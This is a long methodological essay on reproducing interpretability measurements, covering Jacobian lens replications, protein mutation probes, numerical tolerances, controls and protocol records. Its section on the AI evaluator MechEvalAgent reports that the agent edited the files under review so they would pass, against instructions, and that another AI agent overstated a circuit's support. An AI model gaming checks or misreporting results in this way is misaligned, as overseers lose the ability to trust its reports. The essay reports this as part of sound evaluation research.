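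The beginner also tested later tokens, up to five places ahead, and the Jacobian lens did 8 to 9 nats worse than the logit lens on GPT-2 small. If that is a difference in average log-probability, as the unit suggests, it is suspiciously large. A uniform guess over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats per token. The Jacobian lens must have done worse than that unless the logit lens typically gave the right token a probability of around 10% or more, which is unlikely five places ahead.

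The Jacobian lens's rank for the right token at the first layer is further evidence of this. With GPT-2's built-in bias towards common tokens removed, the rank was 40,992, whereas random guessing would give about 25,000. A lens that picked up no information would also be near 25,000, so something was pushing the right answer down. The cause could be a fault in the fit, or it could be GPT-2 itself, which has a few dimensions with very large values. The lens multiplies the whole activation by J, including any large part that is the same for every input, and that part could outweigh the rest.

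A lens can also easily improve the rank without reading anything from the model. When the beginner kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J, the Jacobian lens won at 7 of 11 layers. But its top choices over all 60 prompts were only nine different tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often the right answer, so a lens that always puts them at the top gets a good rank. Part of the improvement from skipping tokens could have the same cause, and the beginner doesn't report checking for this.

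### Replications that worked

Nanda and two colleagues refitted the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 prompts of 128 tokens, skipping the first four tokens because of their large activations. They computed the derivatives up to the second-to-last layer instead of the last. They reproduced the experiments on multilingual concepts and on typing errors. Swapping concepts inside the model changed its reports, but only weakly.

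Other experiments went less well. On questions that require an intermediate fact, such as identifying a country before naming its capital, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate fact. A lens on intermediate steps should not give that result. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which he suggests could be due to his team's own error or a weaker model. Those explanations are reasonable for a quick replication, but the claims about poetry and arithmetic remain untested on open models.

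*JLence* worked from another writer's account of the method and used Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its finite-difference errors were between 0.5% and 2.1%, far larger than the GPT-2 figure, which came from higher-precision arithmetic. This check also depends on a convention, the step size. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the error was 0.5% with a step of 0.1, 7% with a step of 0.01 and 33% with a step of 0.001, because a smaller step leaves a smaller difference between large numbers, which rounding distorts more. A developer who used too small a step might have looked for a bug in correct code.

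On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, *JLence* also compared each lens's top word with the model's own next token. The logit lens tied with or beat the Jacobian lens in the middle layers, much as it had on GPT-2. On the 7-billion-parameter model the Jacobian lens was ahead, agreeing with the model 10.7% of the time at layer 19, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. Size seems to matter on this test, but on others the Jacobian lens can win in a small model too. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, tests both lenses on a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, using six sets of prompts from Anthropic's paper. The Jacobian lens beats the logit lens on all six, scoring 0.781 against 0.432 on typing errors.

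The GPT-2 result is therefore weak evidence against the method. Like other work, it suggests that the Jacobian lens predicts the next token poorly in small models, but it leaves open whether the lens can find intermediate concepts in GPT-2. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a reply to the GPT-2 result or to Jacopin.

### Looking for introspection in Llama

In the third experiment, Anthropic added a vector for a concept to a Claude model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success if the model said it noticed something, named the concept, did so before its own text could have revealed the concept, and stayed coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength.

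An independent researcher tried this on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and got no successes in 400 trials, and no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. Several settings had no direct equivalent in Llama. The researcher placed the injection at layer 84 of 126 to match the relative depth in Claude, and later tried layers 70, 90 and 100. The researcher had to find the injection strengths, from 5 to 18, by trial, because the same strength has a different effect in a model with larger or smaller activations. To fit the model on rented hardware, the researcher stored its weights in 8-bit precision. Cost also limited the test to two concepts, "love" and text in all capitals, while Anthropic had used many.

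The injection affected Llama, which kept naming the concept at high strengths, but its text was nonsense. At low strengths, its text was coherent but never mentioned the concept. Claude had a range of strengths in between at which it named the concept in coherent text.

The 400 trials covered two concepts, five strengths and two prompt formats, so each combination got only 20 trials. If the true success rate at the best combination were 20%, as in Claude, the chance of seeing no successes in 20 trials would be about 1%. If it were 5%, the chance would be 36%. So the experiment makes a rate like Claude's unlikely at the settings tried, but it doesn't rule out a low one. The researcher tentatively attributes the difference to Anthropic's training, but the reduced precision or the choice of concepts could also explain it.

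### Telling the causes apart

A failed reimplementation can have at least four causes, and each calls for a different check:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| A fault in the new code | Run the original code and the new code on the same model and inputs, and compare intermediate values |
| A missing parameter | Vary it over a wide range and see whether any value brings the result back |
| A different model | Run the original code on the new model, or test a series of models of increasing size |
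| A false claim | Run the new code, with controls, on the original model |

The order matters because a sweep over strengths means little if the code reads the wrong hook point, and a difference between models is hard to interpret while both the code and the strength are in doubt.

For the Jacobian lens, outsiders can already do the comparison in the first row. *Jacobian Lens*, a public collection on Hugging Face, contains lenses that others have fitted with Anthropic's library. The page for *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* lists the text corpus, 1,000 prompts of up to 128 tokens, 16 skipped tokens, the target layer and the numerical precision. Somebody could use the GPT-2 code to fit a lens for the same model with these settings, then compare the matrices. Running Anthropic's library on GPT-2 small would be a more direct test. If its lens also did worse at every layer, the new code would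 no longer be a likely cause.

Jacopin had no access to the original features, but could compare the new CLT code with a public reference implementation. The strongest features matched in 90 of 90 cases, with a relative error of at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. This comparison rules out many faults in applying a CLT, but doesn't cover the choice of features, where the two studies differ most.

Only Anthropic can do the check in the last row for its closed models. Jacopin's result and the Llama result are evidence about whether the findings extend to other models, but the first can't show that Claude 3.5 Haiku improvises its rhymes, and the second can't show that Claude Opus fails to notice injected concepts. The Jacobian lens is different because Gurnee and colleagues present it as a method for language models in general, so if a sound reimplementation failed on an open model, that would count against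 the method. A company can make such failures easier to interpret without releasing its model by running its method on an open one and publishing the inputs, settings and intermediate values.

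## Checking released probes and analysis code

When the model, the probe and the data are all public, outsiders can check every step of a measurement. Goodfire, an interpretability company, made one such release. *MAPS*, by ching-goodfire, describes the probes, which predict whether a mutation in a protein causes disease.

### What a user needs to get the same score

The probes use activations from ESM-C 6B, a protein language model that treats each amino acid as a token. MAPS covers mutations that replace one amino acid with another. To score a mutation, the code runs the model on the original and mutated proteins, then subtracts the original's layer 80 activations from the mutant's at every position. It keeps the 256 positions where the two activations differ most in direction. The probe multiplies the differences at these positions by each of two learned matrices, computes the covariance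 between the two results, and applies a linear classifier to it.

The release contains six such probes, two for each of three ways of choosing the training data, trained with different random seeds. Their AUROCs range from 0.9442 to 0.9463 on 12,565 mutations from ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants and their clinical significance. The test proteins have no close relatives in the training data. If they did, a probe could do well by recognising the protein, because harmful mutations are much more common in some genes than in others.

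To obtain one of these AUROCs, a user has to match at least these conventions:

| Step | Convention in MAPS | A mistake that raises no error |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation | Positions count from 1 | Replacing the neighbouring amino acid |
| Tokens | Drop the start and end tokens | Keeping them |
| Layer | 80 | 78, which the bundle's 159 other probes use |
| Difference | Mutant minus original, without rescaling | Standardising each dimension |
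| Positions | The 256 with the highest 1 − cosine, or all in a shorter protein | A fixed window around the mutation |
| Score | Probability of the harmful class | Probability of the harmless class |

The published AUROCs belong to single probes, but the example code averages the probabilities from two seeds, so somebody who runs it shouldn't expect to match any row of the results table. Averaging also requires a convention, because averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds can rank mutations differently. If two probes give mutation A probabilities of 0.99 and 0.40, and both give mutation B 0.80, then B ranks higher by average probability (0.80 against 0.695) but A ranks higher by average log-odds (2.1 against 1.4).

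"Layer 80" is ambiguous about numbering and normalisation, as described earlier. Reproducing the activations also requires knowing whether long proteins were processed whole or in pieces, because the two methods give different results. Nearly half of the dataset's 200,913 variants are in proteins of more than 1,022 amino acids.

The files for these six probes contain only weights, so rebuilding one requires Goodfire's own probe class. The page gives the sizes of the probe's parts and a total of 344,450 parameters. Two matrices of 2,560 × 64, two of 64 × 128, and an output layer of 128 × 2 with two biases account for 344,322. The remaining 128 could be biases on the two 64-wide results or on the 128-wide layer, so a reimplementation can have the right number of parameters and still be wrong. The weight files would probably show where the biases belong.

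The release doesn't compare the probes with established predictors such as AlphaMissense and REVEL on the same variants. It also doesn't include a probe that averages the differences instead of taking their covariance, or one that uses only the mutant's activations. The AUROCs therefore show that the probes separate the two classes well, but not that they outperform existing tools or that the more elaborate steps help.

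Comparing a probe with a simple baseline can make a good score less impressive. In an earlier set of probes on a smaller protein model, the active-site probe had an AUROC of 0.945, but a baseline that used only the identity of the amino acid reached 0.919.

### Comparing one stage at a time

If a user's AUROC doesn't match, any stage of the computation could be the cause. The quickest way to find it is to compare intermediate values in the order the code computes them and stop at the first difference, because that difference affects every later stage.

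| Stage | What to compare | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Token ids | Every integer, including special tokens | None |
| Activations | The vector at each layer and token | A few times the measured numerical noise |
| Pooled features | Which positions the code kept, then the values | Positions exact except for near-ties; values as for activations |
| Scores | Every example, starting from the same features | About 0.00001 |
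| Metric | The final number, starting from the same scores | Every printed digit |

After correcting the first difference, the user continues down the table. The user can also start at a later stage by feeding the published output of the previous stage into their own code. MAPS includes the pooled differences for every variant (154 GB) and the score of every test variant, so a user can check a new version of the probe without running the six-billion-parameter model. The tolerance for scores is based on a similar comparison in MAPS, where two ways of running the bundle's other 159 probes agreed to within 0.000007.

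The stored rows don't include token ids or the two original sets of activations, so a user whose pooled differences don't match will have to do more work to tell a tokenisation error from a wrong layer.

If a user forgets to drop the start token, every position number is too high by one. The subtraction still lines up because both proteins have a start token, and the covariance is a sum over positions that doesn't depend on their numbers. The only change to the score's inputs is that a special token may replace one or two of the 256 positions, which could easily leave the AUROC unchanged to three decimals. Comparing the stored position numbers would reveal the mistake.

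ching-goodfire reports that recomputing all six AUROCs from the stored scores gave the published values. This checks only the last stage, which can go wrong too. Noël, who studied sparse autoencoder latents, compared ablation effects at nearby tokens as ratios. Taking a median for each latent before forming the ratio gave results that differed from those based on individual observations by factors of 0.97 to 1.35.

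### Numerical noise and tolerances

Two correct implementations may produce different activations because computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, since both sums round back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. On graphics processors, the order depends partly on the shape of the input, so running the same text in a longer batch can change its activations.

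In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in two models that take both images and text. They were training probes to detect requests that are unsafe because of what a photograph shows. The models ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits.

| Comparison | Difference between activations |
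|---|---|
| SmolVLM2, two extraction programs | None |
| Qwen3-VL, two extraction programs, first layer tested | 0.002 (median over examples of the largest difference) |
| The same, deepest layer tested | 0.83, where activations have a standard deviation of 5.54 |
| One model on one device and on several | 0.5% of the vector's length on average, at most 2.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, with activations filed under the wrong example and layer | About 300 |

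No fixed tolerance suits all these cases. In Qwen3-VL, a limit of 0.01 would reject correct activations from the deepest layer, while a limit of 1 would be too loose to be useful at the first layer.

Cosine similarity is a less reliable check, since it stayed above 0.99 even for the misfiled activations. This can happen when all activations share a large component. If the shared part is ten times as long as the part specific to each example, and the specific parts are perpendicular, two unrelated examples have a cosine of 100/101, or about 0.99. Subtracting the average activation first makes the comparison much stricter.

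Zhang and colleagues also nearly mistook numerical noise for a discovery. In both models, the image comes before the request, and each token receives information only from earlier ones, so changing the request can't affect the image's activations. When the request changed, these activations stayed the same in SmolVLM2 but changed in Qwen3-VL, as though information from the request had reached the image tokens.

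The researchers then replaced the request with meaningless filler of the same length. At the deepest layer, removing the request had moved the activations by 2.06, and the filler moved them by 2.60. The shift therefore came from the input's length, not its content. Once every version had the same length, the difference was exactly zero. In a test of 64 examples, changing which examples shared a batch had no effect, though that may not hold on other hardware.

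A sensible tolerance lies between the noise and the smallest error the check should detect. To measure the noise, a user can run the reference code twice with a harmless change between runs, such as a different device. To test the tolerance, the user can damage a copy of the data, for example by shuffling the rows or substituting the next layer's activations. Zhang and colleagues ran this second test on all 12 of their activation files. Their alignment check accepted every original and rejected every scrambled copy.

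MAPS needs extra care here because it subtracts two similar activations. Near 100, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.5, so 100.24 becomes 100 and 100.26 becomes 100.5. The difference is then 0.5 instead of 0.02. Rounding can also swap the 256th and 257th positions if they nearly tie, which replaces one row of the pooled data. Swaps at the cut-off are harmless, but a position missing from the top of the ranking is a problem.

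### When two AUROCs really differ

A published confidence interval is too wide a tolerance for a reimplementation that uses the same weights and test variants, because the interval describes how much the AUROC would vary with other test variants. One of the MAPS probes has an AUROC of 0.9448 with an interval of 0.9406 to 0.9488. A reimplementation that gets 0.9440 is well inside that interval. However, the test set contains 6,095 × 6,470, or about 39 million, pairs of a harmful and a harmless mutation, so a gap of 0.0008 means that at least 31,000 pairs have changed order.

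Sampling error matters when the question is whether one probe is better than another. For an AUROC of A with n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples, a standard approximation is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

For the MAPS test set, this gives a standard error of 0.0021 and a 95% interval 0.0084 wide. The published intervals are about 0.0082 wide. ching-goodfire points out that the release doesn't record whether they come from resampling variants or genes, but the close match suggests they come from resampling variants. If so, they are probably too narrow, because the variants come from only 581 proteins and variants in the same protein tend to be alike.

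The standard error of the difference between two AUROCs also depends on the correlation ρ between them:

SE_diff = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ·SE₁·SE₂)

If both probes have a standard error of 0.0021, the smallest difference that counts as significant at the 5% level is:

| Test data | ρ | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Different variants for each probe | 0 | 0.0058 |
| The same variants | 0.80 | 0.0026 |
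| The same variants | 0.95 | 0.0013 |

A test set with many difficult variants lowers both AUROCs, and this effect cancels in their difference. To account for this without estimating ρ, a researcher can resample the test variants with replacement a few thousand times, each time computing both AUROCs on the same sample and recording the difference. Sampling whole proteins instead of variants would also allow for similarity between variants of the same protein.

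The AUROCs of the six MAPS probes differ by at most 0.0021. ching-goodfire concludes from the overlapping intervals that the three ways of choosing training data are indistinguishable. Overlap doesn't establish this for probes tested on the same variants, since a difference of 0.0021 would be significant if ρ were above about 0.87. But a paired test might not favour any of the three, because the probes with the highest and lowest AUROCs were trained on data chosen the same way. Those two differ in their seed and slightly in their number of training variants. Their difference is also the largest of 15 possible ones, so it should be held to a stricter threshold. The scores are public, so anyone can run the test.

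### Faults that leave the file looking normal

The misfiled activations in Zhang and colleagues' project came from a single wrong step. Their program processed examples in batches. For each batch it saved the activations from the first layer, then those from the next, and so on, all in one long list. At the end it reshaped the list as though it contained all examples for the first layer, followed by all examples for the second. With two layers, four examples and batches of two, the result would be:

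| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed as layer 1 | layer 1, example 1 | layer 1, example 2 | layer 2, example 1 | layer 2, example 2 |
| Filed as layer 2 | layer 1, example 3 | layer 1, example 4 | layer 2, example 3 | layer 2, example 4 |

The file had the right shape and its first few rows were correct, so a quick look would have missed the error. The researchers noticed it because a second program gave different activations for the same examples.

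They considered an indexing error early but rejected it because the closest match to an example's activation was usually in an unrelated row of the other file. Misfiled rows would produce that pattern, so the result was evidence for an indexing error. They later found the error by searching the saved file for one known activation.

Another fault in the same project changed a conclusion. The code paired a list of comparisons, item by item, with a list that assigned examples to the training or test set. The second list had two entries per comparison, so comparison 100 got the assignment that belonged to comparison 50. The code stopped at the end of the shorter list without warning.

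Zhang and colleagues found the error because they had written the assignment twice and the two versions disagreed. The correction changed the numbers only modestly, but the old results had favoured the probe over a slower method that runs the model a second time with safety instructions. In one corrected comparison, the slower method detected 60.2% of unsafe cases and the probe detected 51.6%.

A third discrepancy came from a difference in preprocessing, not a bug in either program. Two pipelines assigned examples to splits by hashing the request text, but only one normalised the text first. Their test sets had 234 and 238 examples, and the same probe detected 88.0% of unsafe cases in one and 84.0% in the other.

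Random numbers can cause smaller mismatches. If a script uses one random number generator for all its confidence intervals and somebody adds an analysis at the top, every later interval uses different random draws and shifts slightly, although neither the data nor the formulas have changed. With 1,000 resamples, each end of a MAPS interval would typically move by about 0.0002. A reader could mistake this shift in the fourth decimal for a real change. Giving each interval its own seed prevents these shifts.

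A correction can also seem not to matter because the analysis never uses it. If somebody saves corrected labels in a new file but the analysis still loads the old one, the results stay exactly the same. You can test for this by reversing every label in the new file and rerunning only the evaluation. An AUROC of A should become 1 − A, and if it doesn't change, the evaluation isn't reading that file.

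### Positive controls

Code can run as intended and still be unable to detect what the researcher is looking for. A positive control checks for this problem by applying the measurement to a case where the result should be positive.

In September 2026, Reblitz-Richardson described a measurement that failed this test. The study tested whether the direction a model uses to decide whether to refuse lies within a three-dimensional subspace built from moral concepts. The score is the length of the direction's projection onto the subspace, from 0 if the direction is perpendicular to 1 if it lies inside. For the positive control, Reblitz-Richardson left out one moral direction at a time, built the subspace from the others, and projected the omitted direction onto it. Related directions should score much higher than random ones.

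At the token just before OLMo-3's reply, the control, a direction known to be moral, scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions with the same covariance as the activations. The score therefore did not distinguish a known moral direction from a random one at that token, so a low score for refusal there would not have shown that refusal is unrelated to morality.

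Reblitz-Richardson writes that the control fell below where random directions project, which overstates the result, because 0.557 marks the top of the random range and not its middle. The study also gives a way to estimate the middle. If activations vary equally in d dimensions, a random direction's squared projection onto a k-dimensional subspace averages k/d. When the variation is unequal, the participation ratio provides an effective number of dimensions:

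PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. OLMo-3's activations have thousands of dimensions, but PR at this token is only 14.7. With the variance concentrated in so few dimensions, a typical random direction should score about √(3/14.7), or 0.45, which is inside the control's range.

A measurement can still be useful when the participation ratio is low. GPT-OSS-20B also has a low ratio (12.8 after standardising the activations), but its moral control scored 0.53, above the random threshold of 0.48. The control is a better guide than the participation ratio to whether a position is usable.

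Zhang and colleagues needed a positive control for a different reason. They retrained their probes without the user's request, and the probes did about as well as before on two public benchmarks. This could mean either that the activations contained nothing useful about the request or that the benchmarks didn't require it. The researchers then built a set of 198 photographs, each paired with one harmless and one harmful request. On this set, removing the request lowered AUROC from 0.87–0.96 to exactly 0.5. The method could therefore detect dependence on the request, so the earlier result reflected the benchmarks, in which no photograph appears with both labels.

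Negative controls can show that an effect isn't specific to the direction being tested. Reblitz-Richardson had reported that pushing Llama's activations along a "harmfulness" direction reversed 23% of its decisions to refuse or comply. In a later test that included random directions of the same length, the harmfulness direction reversed none, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 61% or 83%, depending on the strength of the push. The number of reversals is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents harmfulness.

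### Checks by people and by an AI evaluator

In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu and colleagues studied how models resolve conflicts between a fact learned in training and a false statement in the prompt, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues repaired the original code, which was spread over several branches, and reran it for *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025). They reproduced the main findings, including that a few attention heads largely determine the outcome. In Llama 3.1 8B, which the original study hadn't tested, the heads were much less specialised.

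Dotsinski and colleagues also checked the original paper's claim that each model's 10,000 prompts included only those it completed correctly before researchers added the false statement. They found that 9,137 of Pythia 6.9B's prompts qualified, but only 5,179 of GPT-2 small's did. Rerunning the experiments alone would not have revealed this. The original filter may have used a different convention or failed to run on part of the data. The findings held on properly filtered prompts, so the error did not matter much, but nobody could have known that without the check.

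This kind of work is slow. Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, the AI evaluator described earlier, to do more of it. It runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and divides the work among specialised agents. Some compare the claims with the code and results. Others run the code, repeat the experiment without seeing the original report, or test whether the finding applies to another model or new data. A separate agent compares the repeated experiment with the original to guard against invented results.

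Four fifths of the 30 projects had at least one coherence failure, meaning a mismatch between the claims, plan and evidence. In one project, an AI agent working on the GPT-2 name task reported strong support for a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which means the isolated circuit scored the wrong name higher than the right one. In another project, removing the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

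The evaluator agreed with human experts on more than 80% of checks in every category. That figure includes checks that both marked as passed, so the counts of failures are more informative. The evaluator found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, and reported another 51 that they had missed. Only one expert examined each project, taking 2.2 hours on average, while the evaluator typically took around one hour for human-written projects and less than half an hour for projects by AI agents.

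These counts also give a rough estimate of how many failures both the evaluator and the experts missed. The evaluator found 77% of the failures that the experts found. If it found 77% of all failures, its total of 118 implies about 153 overall. The two lists together contain 138, so about 15 are on neither list. The estimate assumes that all the reported failures are real, and that the failures the experts missed were no harder for the evaluator to find than those they found.

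The evaluator also needs supervision. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, despite instructions not to. After Bai and colleagues restricted its access and tracked changes to the files, it still occasionally altered code that it should have copied exactly.

### Whether independent checks share errors

Separate checkers may miss the same errors. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment with 27 programs that students at two universities had written independently from one specification. They ran the programs on a million random inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than independent failures would explain.

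This happens when some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of inputs. If the failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01%. But if all the failures occur among the hardest 2% of inputs, where each program fails half the time, both fail on 0.5%, fifty times as often. The same reasoning applied to Bai and colleagues' counts suggests that more than 15 failures escaped both the experts and the evaluator.

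Knight and Leveson tested an idea for safety-critical systems, in which several programs vote on the answer. Comparing two implementations of a measurement is less demanding, because it reveals a problem whenever the two disagree, even if both are wrong. The comparison fails only if they give the same wrong answer. This is likely with measurement conventions, since two people who read the same vague description may well fill the gap in the same way.

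Independent implementations may also all follow the same flawed plan correctly, in which case adding more of them won't reveal the flaw. Zhang and colleagues' second implementation exposed the misaligned lists, but the corrected results still came from splitting the data by request. In one benchmark, 58.5% of examples shared a photograph with the training data. When the researchers split by photograph, the share of unsafe cases that the Qwen3-VL probe detected fell from 88.0% to 29.9%.

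AI agents built on one model seem especially likely to overlook the same faults, because they have the same training and probably make similar guesses. If each of MechEvalAgent's three runs independently overlooked a given fault 20% of the time, all three would overlook it 0.8% of the time. But if the model can't recognise that fault at all, three runs are no better than one. Bai and colleagues suggest combining different models in future work, but they haven't tested whether this helps.

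There is some evidence that reviewing work in a new session helps, even with the same model. Reblitz-Richardson, who used Claude extensively for code and drafting, reports that the faulty fragility measure was reread many times without objection during the sessions that produced it. A review with no memory of those sessions found the error. This is one case, and Reblitz-Richardson notes that the study can't include failures nobody caught, so the number that such reviews miss is unknown.

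Researchers could measure how often two agents miss the same errors by planting known ones in working code. Suppose they plant 100, such as a duplicated start token or a shifted layer, and each agent misses 20. If the misses were independent, both agents would miss about 4 of the same errors. If both miss the same 18, the second agent catches only 2 that the first missed, and a different model or a person would be a better use of the effort.

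Some checks have a right answer that doesn't come from another implementation, so two agents with the same misconception can't pass them just by agreeing with each other. For example, if a model reads the image before the request, the request can't change the image's activations. Similarly, if attributions should add up to the residual stream, the ratio of their sum to the residual stream must be 1. These checks cover only the properties that somebody thought to derive.

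## What a protocol record should contain

Many of the errors described so far went unnoticed because the code computed a value that would have revealed them and then discarded it. Yen's pipeline, for example, had the duplicated start token in memory on every run. A protocol record is a machine-readable statement of every convention a measurement used, stored with the result. The table shows which entry would have revealed each error. The rerun column assumes the original library versions.

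| Case | Number it gave | Would a rerun catch it? | Would a reimplementation? | Field that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token added twice (Yen) | AUROC 0.534, at chance | No | Yes, unless it tokenises in the same two steps | Token ids |
| Pairs divided between training and test (Yen) | Accuracy 0.244 instead of 0.56 | No | Yes, if it keeps pairs together | Split unit |
| Newline read instead of the answer (Rios-Sialer and colleagues) | 93% instead of 99.2% | No | Only if it reads another token | Position rule and the token it selected |
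| Only 20 examples used (Bai and colleagues) | 0.66 instead of 0.72 | No | Yes, and one did | Number of inputs |
| Layer returns a tensor, not a tuple (Dumas) | One text per batch instead of all | Only with another library version | Yes, if it indexes the output differently | Library versions, activation shape |
| Normalisation skipped in attribution (Reblitz-Richardson) | 3.05 instead of 1 | No | Yes, if it includes the normalisation | Side of the normalisation |
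| Each dictionary measured at its own top token (Noël) | Same token for 13.9% of latents | No | Not if it follows the same rule | Token index of each measurement |
| Start token counted in explained variance (Noël) | −3.5 instead of 0.863 | No | Yes, if it leaves the token out | Mask |
| Padding averaged with speech (Bourrel and colleagues) | Error of unknown size | No | Yes, if it masks the padding | Mask |
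| Circuit tested by nodes or by edges (Miller and colleagues) | 87% or close to 150% | No | Yes, if it chooses differently | Ablation and metric formula |
| Wrong key in ROME's code (Gupta and colleagues) | 57.53 instead of 80.20 after 5,000 edits | No | Only on single updates or long sequences | None; needs a reference test |
| Transcoder input taken after the MLP (Jacopin) | Feature at 0.98 instead of 0 | No | Yes | Hook point |
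| Steering strength unpublished (Jacopin) | Best value between 1 and 25 | No | No, it has to guess | Intervention strength |
| Activations filed under the wrong example (Zhang and colleagues) | Values off by about 300 | No | Yes, and one did | A key for every row |
| Data split by request, not photograph (Zhang and colleagues) | 88.0% detected instead of 29.9% | No | Not if it follows the same plan | Split unit |

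In two rows, a second implementation actually revealed the error. The other entries in the two middle columns are judgements. Most of the reimplementation entries depend on the second team happening to choose differently, which a stored value doesn't require.

The circuit row is not an error in the same sense, since both scores follow from defensible choices.

### The fields

**Model and tokenizer revision.** A repository's owner can replace its files without renaming it, so the record needs the commit hash of the exact version used. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of what a Gemma 4 model represents before it makes a choice, gives the full 40-character hash. The record also needs the tokenizer's revision, because the tokenizer's files and chat template can change while the weights stay the same.

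**Rendered prompt, token ids and special tokens.** The record needs the rendered prompt, which is the string after the code has applied any chat template. It also needs the token ids, because a description in words can leave the special tokens unclear. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), which studies conflicts between a prompt and a model's memory, uses "default special-token handling". That default adds a start token for Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 but none for Qwen2.5. The paper explains this, but a reader couldn't tell from the phrase alone.

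The duplicated start token also appeared in published code. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) builds on Attention Tracker, a program that uses a model's attention to detect malicious instructions hidden in data. Attention Tracker's original code added a second start token, so every later token was one position past the index the code used for it. The code also measured the instruction's length by tokenising it separately, which added a start token to the count. It therefore summed attention over the wrong stretches of text.

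According to the paper, the length error also affects Qwen2. *Rewired or Gated?* states that Qwen2.5 defines no start token, which is hard to reconcile with this error because the tokenizer would then have nothing to add. Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 may differ, and printing the token ids of one instruction would settle the question.

**Hook point and layer number.** The record should give the module's name in the model's own code, whether the measurement uses the module's input or output, and whether that value is taken before or after normalisation. It should state whether layers are numbered from 0 or 1. If the study changes the model, the record should also give the exact operation and its strength.

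The phrase "ablating the refusal direction at one layer" could describe either of two operations that had opposite effects on refusals in OLMo-3. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested both. The first edited one layer's weights so that the layer could no longer write along the direction, and the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero. The second removed the direction from one layer's output at every token, including whatever earlier layers had written along it. Of 100 harmful requests, the model then refused 33 that it had previously answered and answered 17 that it had previously refused, a net increase of 16 refusals.

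**Position rule, pooling and mask.** The record should give the position rule along with the index and token it selected in each example. *Before the Choice* reads the "last pre-answer token", which is clear only to someone who has the rendered prompt. The mask lists the tokens that an average leaves out.

**Scaling statistics.** The record should include the means and standard deviations themselves and identify the data they came from. Scaling can change a comparison between models even without a probe. Reblitz-Richardson compares the effective number of dimensions at the token where four models decide whether to refuse:

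| Model | Raw | Standardised | Plotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 14.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 14.2 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 13.5 | 8.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.4 | 12.8 | 12.8 |

GPT-OSS has the second-highest value in the figure, the third-highest in the raw data and the lowest after standardisation. The caption discloses the mixture, but anybody who copies the four plotted numbers into another paper loses that information.

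**Label sign and threshold.** The record has to include what a high score means, the threshold, and the data used to choose the threshold. Tsatsos applied probes for unsafe prompts to a second dataset. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of the second dataset's toxic prompts at the default threshold of zero, but 19% to 34% at a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in the training dataset.

**Split unit and metric formula.** The split unit is the smallest group that must stay together when the data is split into training and test sets, such as a customer, a photograph or a pair of prompts. Tsatsos, for example, kept each type of safe prompt with the unsafe prompts written to resemble it. The metric formula should include the denominator and the unit of resampling for confidence intervals. *Before the Choice* resamples whole families of examples because its 4,800 test examples come from only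 300 independent families.

A protocol record should include library versions and seeds, and should give the number format for each result, because the format can change within a study. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an ablation of 50 latents in a Qwen model overflowed in float16, whose largest value is 65,504. The researchers repeated it in bfloat16, which has a much larger range, so one row of their results uses a different format from the others.

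The program should log its library versions when it runs, because an installation file may allow several versions of the same library. The record should list the seed for each use separately, since a data split and a bootstrap can have different seeds.

### A complete record

Here is a record for an invented probe that detects whether a customer's message asks for a refund. All values are made up and the hashes are shortened.

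```yaml
probe: refund-request, version 2
written_by: score_probe.py, commit 7c1e90a, 2026-10-02 14:10 UTC
model:
  repository: example-org/demo-7b      # 32 layers, width 4096
  commit: 4be1f02
  weights_sha256: a91c                 # covers all four weight files
tokenizer_commit: 4be1f02
input:
  texts: test.jsonl, 500 texts, sha256 0d77
  chat_template: none
  special_tokens: one start token (id 1), added by the tokenizer
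  padding_side: right
  rendered_prompts: prompts.jsonl, sha256 c3e8
  token_ids: ids.jsonl, sha256 52fb
activation:
  module: model.layers.19
  side: output, before any normalisation
  numbering: layers count from 0; same vector as hidden_states[20]
  position: last token that is not padding
  positions_read: positions.jsonl, sha256 e014
  pooling: none
  mask: padding
  shape: [500, 4096]
scaling:
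  statistics: scaling.npz (m and s per dimension), sha256 9b2d
  source: the 1600 training texts
score:
  formula: sum(w * (h - m) / s) + b, no logistic function
  weights: probe.npz, sha256 77a0
  high_means: the message asks for a refund
  threshold: 0.35
  threshold_source: 400 validation texts, 5% false positives
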